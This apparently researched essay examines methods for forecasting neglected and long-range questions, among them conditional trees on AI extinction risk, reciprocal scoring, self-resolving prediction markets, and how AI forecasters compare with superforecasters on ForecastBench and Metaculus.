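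The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version on a forecasting site called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025. In the first, tension between the United States and China had risen while the AI industry boomed. In the second, tension had fallen and the industry had boomed with a remote, global workforce. In the third, tension had risen, the economy had weakened, and AI companies relied more on defence money. The paper leaves out a future with less tension and a declining industry because the experts consulted thought it unlikely.

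They then listed trends that would lead to each future and found statistics to represent each trend. For tension with China they used trade, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, who predicted each statistic after seeing its history. The researchers also used a formula to extend each statistic's historical trend. They divided the gap between the crowd's forecast and the formula's by the width of the formula's 95% range, so a gap counts for more when a statistic is usually steady.

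Trade between the two countries in 2020 shows how the scoring works. The formula gave $635 billion with a range $151 billion wide, and the crowd's average forecast was $510 billion. The crowd therefore expected a departure from trend of −0.8, which is the difference between the two forecasts divided by the width of the range. Actual trade was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5, so the crowd's error was 0.3.

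CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* covers the first 16 statistics to settle. The crowd's average error was 0.34, and that of the formula projecting from historical data was about 0.55. The crowd did better on eight, worse on three and about the same on five. The sample is small, and on some questions forecasters could already see data for part of the period they were predicting, although checking against earlier forecasts changed the results little.

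The result is encouraging, since simple trend rules were hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, but it is about the statistics, and the sponsor wanted to know about the futures. Page and colleagues read the early forecasts as favouring the two futures with rising tension. Adding up their published figures with equal weights would have put the other future first, because forecasters expected remote software jobs to depart from trend by 5.2 and no other trend in the set to depart by more than 0.6. The researchers declined to add up the trends because they thought this would magnify any error in choosing and weighting them. That was sensible, but it meant they had to rely on judgment to get from the short questions to the large one.

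One of the forecasts behind that judgment was wrong. The crowd expected the Pentagon's AI spending to come in well above trend, which pointed to the two high-tension futures, but it came in below trend. The judgment still looks right, since tension rose by 2025 and the AI industry boomed. But it wasn't a bold forecast in 2020, and one set of scenarios can't show whether the method works.

Clusters of short questions may be more useful for finding out why people disagree. In a later trial, CSET interviewed 17 people with a stake in the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and divided them into those who expected the relationship to improve over five years and those who didn't. Nearly 400 Foretell forecasters answered the same short questions. The two groups differed most clearly on three questions: how many Americans would have low confidence in the military, how much revenue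 the big technology companies would earn, and how much they would receive in defence contracts. On all three, the forecasters sided with the group that didn't expect improvement.

The groups also disagreed about what one of the signs would mean. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger American technology sector would improve the relationship, and none of the others did. If people disagree about the 60% and the 20%, they can each update correctly from their own estimates after seeing the same sign and still disagree as much as before.

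### Conditional trees

CSET's researchers chose their own statistics, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asked people which events would change their minds and measured by how much. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would shift that probability, usually at three successive dates. The answers form a tree that branches on whether each event happens, with a revised risk at the end of each path. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

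The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with exact rules. They chose a shortlist using answers from eight superforecasters, who spent about a minute on each question, and from colleagues standing in for worried experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating how likely the event was and what the risk of extinction would be if it happened. From these estimates the researchers calculated the share of uncertainty each question would remove, the same kind of measure as in the last column of the table above. They did the same for ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

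| Question, by source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Interviews: AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| Interviews: AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, movement or housing, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Interviews: revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | 1.68% |
| Popular sites: success of OpenAI's "superalignment" project | 0.28% |
| Popular sites: a long-standing bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |

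Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The popular questions are about as uninformative as the weak sign in the earlier example, but people ask them for their own sake, not as signs of something else.

These scores measure what forecasters say would change their minds. Nobody will know for a long time whether the events really have anything to do with extinction. The scores also depend on very few people. McCaslin and colleagues found that opinions of each question varied widely, so one enthusiast could put a question near the top. Some of these colleagues had worked closely with the worried experts, but their guesses about which questions those experts would find informative were a poor guide to the experts' answers.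 A question the team had drawn at random from the bottom half came second.

Even a very informative event may not bring the two camps into agreement. The superforecasters said their estimate of the probability of extinction would rise from 0.25% to about 3% if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. The worried experts' estimate would rise from 17% to about 32%. The two estimates would be closer in relative terms, but a minister would still want to know which to believe.

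The method is also slow and laborious, and took more than 20 interviews and 75 sets of rules for one subject. The institute expects one or two questions per interview would usually be enough. The questions are at least public now. The Metaculus series *Conditional Trees* (2024) asks people for the extinction forecast, the four most informative signs, and how each sign would change the forecast. It closes on 1 July 2100.

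### When the stand-in drifts

A question's rules have to let a judge settle it without argument, but such rules can leave out much of what the question was meant to capture. For example, one clause of the 2030 question about shutting people out covers any case in which AI systems freeze assets belonging to at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. It wouldn't cover an AI that quietly refused loans to 10% of the population, though that might worry a regulator more.

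Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI, which settle on Arena's ranking by users' votes, are an extreme case. Asterisk objects that votes are no substitute for objective scores on tasks, and that a week is too short to inform anyone's decisions. A company can climb such a ranking by making its model's answers friendlier or better laid out, without making the model any better at chemistry or programming. A trader who notices this has reason to bet on the friendlier model, so the market will predict the votes rather than the models' abilities.

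A perfect ranking would also be of little use as a sign of how fast AI is advancing, because the order could stay the same even if every company's models became twice as capable in a month. It would be even less useful as an early sign of a disaster. A given company is about as likely to lead in any week whether or not a disaster is coming, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1 and knowing who leads barely changes the estimated risk.

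The stand-in questions in the 2022 tournament were much better than this, but they may have had a milder form of the same problem. The ones that have resolved so far covered topics such as bioweapons, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and scores on AI tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts had commented on the list beforehand, but nobody had checked which questions would be informative about 2100. Accuracy on these questions was not linked to views of the long-run risks. That could mean that short-term questions can't show which long-run beliefs are more accurate, or only that these ones couldn't.

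### What happens if a policy passes, and what the policy does

A sign can warn of a disaster without causing it, just as smoke is useful to a fire brigade even though it doesn't start fires. But a sponsor choosing between policies needs to know what a policy would cause, and a conditional forecast or market price doesn't give that.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a mask mandate, which governments are more likely to impose when an epidemic is bad. Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, and a mandate would cut deaths by a tenth in either.

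| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 90,000 |
| Chance that the government imposes one | 80% | 20% |

If forecasters learn only that there will be a mask mandate, they should think a severe wave 80% likely and expect 306,000 deaths, compared with 160,000 if they learn that there won't be one. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who took the difference as the effect of the mandate would wrongly conclude that it causes 146,000 deaths.

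The same problem affects the combined market described earlier, on whether a law passes and whether an accident follows. Legislators are more likely to pass a safety law after a few near misses, so the market may price an accident as more likely with the law than without it, even if the law reduces the risk.

A government could remove the problem by deciding at random whether to impose the policy, since the decision would then not depend on how bad things were. Few governments would agree to that for a pandemic. Karger and colleagues suggest changing the question instead. Forecasters estimate the outcome as things stand, then again assuming the government imposes the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. The difference is their estimate of the policy's effect. But only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

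### Paying people to predict one another

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions like these, and for questions about 2100. A sponsor recruits skilled forecasters, splits them into two groups that can't communicate with each other, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, aiming for the truth is the obvious way to match them.

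Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they give the same number for deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all repeat the 100 million that a quick search turns up, or all build careful models and arrive at 500 million. Once they have settled on one of these answers, none of them gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too to match her. So the sponsor needs people whom the others expect to do the work.

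Secrets are a harder problem, because a forecaster who has read an article in a little-known language should ignore it, to score well, if the other group won't have seen it. The researchers propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a one-in-ten chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But large teams won't help with something that only the staff of one laboratory know, which could be the most valuable information on questions about pandemics or AI.

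The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that settled within four weeks, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for good Brier scores, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's forecast, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group scored on results.

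This is good evidence that people will work to match a panel they respect. It is weaker evidence about extinction questions, because the panel was competing for prizes based on the real results, which gave it a reason to be accurate. On a question about 2100, neither group's forecasts could be scored against the outcome until then.

The second study was closer to how the method would be used in practice. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each predicted American deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Each team could earn a bonus for matching the other's predictions. After two weeks, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both ranked a bundle of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order near the top, and expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to do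 little that year.

The teams agreed with one another, but their forecasts were too low. Their median forecast of deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was 110,212, and the country had passed 316,000 deaths that year by the end of September. Forecasters paid on results might have missed by as much, since other projections at the time were similar. The teams read the same models and the same news, so their agreement is evidence that the method gives stable answers but little evidence that the answers are right.

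Their ranking of policies is harder to judge. Later research supported the low place they gave to contact tracing and to banning gatherings of more than 50. Several studies found little evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy, although the order they ranked was stricter than most that governments imposed. In a survey after the tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

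Reciprocal scoring also needs a single group worth matching, because otherwise the sponsor's choice of group determines the answer. If a sponsor had paid a superforecaster to match the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, her best answer would have been about 3%, whatever she believed, compared with 0.38% if she had been paid to match other superforecasters.

### Markets that settle on their own last price

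Srinivasan, Karger and Chen turned the same idea into a market in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast, and trade with Hanson's market maker. After each trade, there is a small chance that the market ends. The last forecast is then used in place of the real outcome, so if the last trader leaves the price at 70%, every "yes" contract pays 70 cents.

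The earlier trader bought 585 contracts for $322 and moved the price from 50% to 60%. If the market ends at 70%, she receives about $410 and makes $88. If it ends at 60%, she makes $29, which is also her expected profit in an ordinary market if the true chance is 60%. If later traders push the price back to 50%, she loses $29. She gets her money when the market closes, which could be within weeks, so she doesn't have to wait until 2100.

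A trader might mislead later traders. In one example from the paper, the price starts at 50% and the first trader privately learns something that lowers his estimate to 49%. The next trader knows he could instead have learned something that would have raised it to 99%, but she knows almost nothing else. If he claims 99%, she will believe him and report about 99% too, and he will earn far more than by telling the truth.

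Lying stops working if enough people trade afterwards, each with some independent information, because together they will correct the lie. The market therefore scores only traders who have a certain number of others after them, and pays the last few a flat fee. If the sponsor wants an average of 40 scored traders and ten on a flat fee, the program should give the market a 2% chance of ending after each trade. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest trading is then each person's best strategy as long as the others are honest too. If everyone repeats the opening price, the scored traders earn nothing because nobody has improved on anyone else's forecast.

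The proof assumes that traders are rational and indifferent to risk, that they start from the same beliefs, and that their information is independent given the outcome. Specialists and superforecasters don't start from the same beliefs about AI, so if both came to such a market, the price might depend on which of them traded last. The paper also leaves out the cost of doing research, and it describes experiments as the most important next step.

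*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is harsher. It calls a market of this kind a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives the contracts any value. The review also describes a market on whether published findings would hold up, which paid out based on its final prices because the repeat studies were taking too long. Those prices predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but this doesn't show that paying out on final prices works, because participants traded believing that the real results would decide their pay.

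A sponsor could anchor the price by having a trusted panel make the last trades, an option Srinivasan and colleagues mention. But the sponsor would again be paying earlier traders to predict what the panel will think after seeing their forecasts. Those predictions could still be worth having if the panel is good.

### Testing short questions against long ones

Most of the claims in favour of these methods can be tested on shorter questions, because they don't depend on the question being about 2100. A sponsor could write about 170 large questions that settle in five years, on many subjects, and give each a sign that settles within two. If forecasters put each large event at 10% and expect the sign to raise it to 25%, as in the first example, the signs should appear in about 40 cases. The large event should follow in about ten of those if the forecasters are right about what the signs mean,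 and in about four if the signs carry no information. A few dozen extra cases would make the answer clearer.

The sponsor should also have a second group forecast the large questions after two years, without seeing any signs or trees. This group will have read the news, and if its forecasts are as good as those of the people who updated from the signs, the interviews and rule-writing weren't worth the money.

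Reciprocal scoring and self-settling markets need a similar trial, using questions whose outcomes take two or three years to arrive. Researchers should tell participants that their pay depends only on one another's forecasts, then check those forecasts against the real results. In the June 2021 study, the panel had its own stake in the results. The new trial should remove that stake for half the participants. Comparing the halves would show how much the method's accuracy depends on someone in the chain being paid for accuracy.

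Some evidence will arrive without a new trial, because several of the conditional-tree questions settle by 2030. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check whether forecasters then change their estimates as they said they would. If the 2030 events don't happen, the worried experts should become a little less worried. If forecasters instead find reasons to discount an outcome they said would change their minds, that would show that the trees recorded less about their beliefs than they seemed to.

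None of this would prove that a sign in 2030 helps predict outcomes in 2100. Five years is much shorter than 74, and there are no past cases of human extinction to learn from. But if these methods failed at five years, that would be a strong reason to stop funding their use on questions about the end of the century.

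## Whether AI forecasters end the shortage

Several people who know forecasting well think AI will supply the forecasts that markets and tournaments haven't. Building conditional trees for a single subject was slow work for the Forecasting Research Institute. A language model could repeat that work for pandemics, climate and cyberattacks, even where people would get bored. Its forecasts also don't require anyone to take the other side of a bet or tie up savings for five years.

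### The case for AI forecasters

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the institute, thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. At that rate, an answer that costs $900 from the five-person panel described earlier would cost $9. He adds that officials could upload confidential documents and get detailed reasons with each forecast.

A lower price would also shrink the free-rider problem. A hospital that wouldn't spend $900 on a question that matters only slightly to it might spend $9, so fewer questions would need a sponsor.

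Some forecasts take too much work for people to make at any reasonable price. Alexander describes turning a conditional forecast into a causal one by forecasting every combination of the other factors that might matter. Ten yes/no factors make 1,024 combinations, which would take a person about 17 hours at a minute each. At least one company already sells something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

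AI can already cover more questions than a panel of experts. Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, asked its experts about six events, according to its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). AI systems from three companies also answered questions that the group did not ask the experts, and gave their reasoning.

Dan Schwarz expects AI to solve the problem of reaching users as well. In Asterisk, he bets that people who look up a topic they care about on Polymarket and then ask Claude will prefer Claude's answer, even if it is less accurate. A chatbot can discuss questions too vague for a market to settle and help people decide what to do next. But if people prefer the less accurate answer, competition for users won't make chatbots better forecasters.

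### Scores on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main comparison of AI with superforecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes the original set of 1,000 questions, all about events that hadn't happened yet, so the answers couldn't have been in any model's training data. The human experts beat every model that year.

Half the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark now come from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and share prices, and the other half come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters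 in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

AI systems likely matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that luck could explain the remaining difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above superforecasters on the market questions.

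The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but it acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts that are two years old. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

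### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares AI with people who are forecasting at the same time. Developers enter bots, programs that forecast without human help, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them, then compared the median or average forecast of the ten best bots with that of the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the scores so far. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

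| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individuals still have a small lead. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. Outside these tournaments, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but the rankings support his change of mind. Alexander thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

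On questions that settle within months, AI is about as accurate as the best people. But the typical question Metaculus gives is how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and thousands of analysts already work on that.

### Copying the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, both the models and the superforecasters saw a recent market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None clearly beat it after allowing for the number of entries tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

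A neglected question has no good market price to start from. The institute runs its own baseline models with and without the market price, though these models lack the tools of the best entries. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better, Dominus found that the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. The baseline models therefore had almost no useful information about these questions beyond the market price.

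The best systems do their own research, and there is evidence that this adds something to market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than prices in heavily traded markets, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better), but the average of the two beat either alone. On ForecastBench's market questions, the same system beat the price, scoring 0.075 against 0.097. AI may therefore have more to add where prices are weaker. But the two sets contained different questions, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that the system's comparison with superforecasters used questions that had already settled, so some answers may have leaked into its web searches.

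### Dull, slow and rare

The questions drawn from data have no market price, and AI does best on them. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in the institute's early rankings. That is good evidence that AI can handle dull questions if somebody has been publishing the figures for years.

Many neglected questions have little news coverage and no data series. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small model that forecasts from news articles. It was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and about 30% when they didn't. A larger model would have more background knowledge, but it would still find less news about vaccine supply than about Tesla. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that adding news improved forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because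 models gave rumours too much weight.

There is even less evidence on slow questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that several leading models forecast better than market prices well before an event but worse close to it. This fits the earlier arithmetic on waiting, but the study could score only questions that had already settled, so "well before" can't mean years. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) criticizes live tests in general for being limited to whatever questions are open.

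Long-range track records are also less useful for AI models than for people, because models are replaced so quickly. If the best model of December 2026 answers a five-year question, the result will arrive in 2031, when hardly anyone will still use that model. Sponsors will have to judge a new model's long-range forecasts by older models' results.

Researchers at the institute have tried to get around this with simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran computer games and a disease model to a chosen point, gave 24 AI models a written report of the situation, and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each world 1,000 times from that point to estimate the true chance of each outcome, which nobody can know for a real disaster. If a disaster struck in 15 replays, its true chance was about 1.5%.

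The models did badly on several things that matter for neglected questions:

- In a city-building game, rare events had an average chance of 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and the more capable models overstated the risk less.
- In a strategy game, results 150 turns ahead were above the level that models gave only a 25% chance of passing 56% of the time. The same thing happened with historical measles figures, where the actual number was too high for the forecast 82% of the time at 20 weeks.
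- When told a fact that changed the odds of something else, models usually moved their forecast in the right direction but by the wrong amount. None did better than a rule that ignored the fact and used averages from other games.

If a model made such an error and forecast 15% when the true probability was 1.5%, the health ministry in the earlier example would spend $100 million on its stockpile to avoid an expected loss of $30 million.

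Lee and colleagues mostly ran the models on their lowest reasoning setting, and they didn't test people, who also overstate small risks. More capable models generally scored better, so the errors may shrink as models improve. Alexander reports that the institute found about a year ago that AI was significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and that experts there still think it is behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. He also says AI forecasters, like people, have kept underestimating progress in AI, so sponsors interested mainly in that subject have less reason to rely on them.

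### What would still cost money

AI can write questions as well as answer them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch, Schwarz's company. The system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company reports, then kept the 1,499 that other AI agents judged clear, worthwhile and possible to settle. Many are dull questions that a sponsor might want answered, such as whether Bulgaria would have eight new F-16 fighters by the end of 2025. About 4% turned out to be impossible to settle properly, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

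All of these questions had to resolve within three months, and the system discarded any that an AI agent might not be able to resolve. These requirements exclude most questions in this field, including the earlier one about AI and democracy. People would still have to write the resolution rules for the excluded questions and decide which version of a question a ministry could use.

AI agents also settled the questions, and Bosse and colleagues estimate that they got about 5% wrong. Obscure questions were the hardest to settle, because newspapers don't report, for example, that a minor agency didn't publish a tender. Such errors can make worse forecasts score better. Suppose 100 rare events don't happen, but the agents record five as having happened. Someone who gave each a 2% chance would get a Brier score of 0.0484, and someone who gave each 5% would do slightly better, at 0.0475. With correct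 records, the first person would have scored much better.

Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes a question, or about $13 at $60 an hour. That is far less than a $900 panel but more than the $9 forecast. Running fair comparisons costs more. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts its prizes for bot developers at $175,000 a year, before the cost of professionals and staff. Companies that sell AI forecasts have little reason to pay for a test that might rank them below their competitors, and a hospital spending $9 on a forecast won't pay for one either. Free riding will therefore remain a problem for checking accuracy, and Coefficient Giving, which had invited proposals for better tests, has closed its Forecasting Fund.

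Sponsors may also have to pay to make forecasts public. If everyone asks a chatbot privately, nobody records the answers, so nobody can score them or notice that a risk has doubled. Schwarz concedes that a visible market price might influence institutions more than private conversations do, because decisions often depend on people knowing that others have seen the same information.

### AI traders in thin markets

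AI could also improve the prices in markets that people ignore. The $12 on offer in the thin market described at the start is too little to pay a person for research, but enough for a program that does it for $2. Subsidies could also be smaller. A sponsor had to put about $10,000 at risk in Hanson's market maker to make research worthwhile when it cost $200, but $100 would be enough if the same research cost $2.

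AI traders can make research cheaper, but their owners still forgo interest on money staked on a question that takes five years to settle. AI traders should therefore help most with dull questions that settle soon.

Thin markets contain mistakes for AI forecasters to correct, like the ones that random trades left on Manifold for weeks. FutureSearch put AI traders into a play-money market in January 2024, and Schwarz says they beat most of the people there, even with models that now look primitive. In a simulated market, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that prices moved steadily closer to the true value as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But those agents had accurate information about the true value, which traders on a neglected question lack.

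Adding more AI traders won't correct a mistake they all share. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten AI agents trade on 50 questions with Hanson's market maker, and they tended to be right or wrong together. When the errors of any two traders have a correlation of ρ, N traders are worth about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten traders are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth 2, so a busy market can contain very little independent judgment. The agents mostly ran on one small model from 2024, but using different companies' models may not help enough. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlated errors among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on Metaculus questions.

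This evidence comes from simulations, play-money results and tests on popular questions. No one has yet measured how AI traders affect real prices on neglected questions, although Polymarket's public records would make this fairly easy. A sponsor could give an AI trader a small budget, let it trade in a randomly chosen half of the thinnest markets, and compare the accuracy of prices in the two halves.

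### A test on neglected questions

A direct test would start with officials listing questions that matter to their decisions, before anyone checked whether a market or news outlet covers them. The sponsor would pair each question with a popular one that settles at about the same time. Several AI systems, a panel of five people and a simple trend rule would all forecast the answers without seeing one another's forecasts or any market price. About 440 neglected questions should be enough to detect a difference of 0.02 in the Brier score, under the same assumptions as the subsidy trial. The panels would cost about $400,000 for the neglected questions alone, the AI forecasts perhaps $4,000, and settling the questions by hand about $6,000.

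If AI matched the panels on neglected questions as well as on popular ones, sponsors could stop paying people for most forecasts and spend the money on choosing questions and checking results. If it matched them only on the popular ones, much of its record on ForecastBench and Metaculus would be due to the traders and journalists who had already worked on those questions. The questions should settle at six months, two years and five years, because AI might do well at six months but do worse than the trend rule at five years.

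Researchers may not need to wait until 2031 for that last result. A developer could train a model only on text written before 2015 and ask it what would happen by 2020 and 2025. Lee and colleagues warn against trusting companies' stated cut-off dates, so the developer would have to control the training text. Such a model would be weaker than current ones, but its results would show how quickly an AI's accuracy falls as it forecasts up to ten years ahead, and whether it falls faster than the trend rule's.
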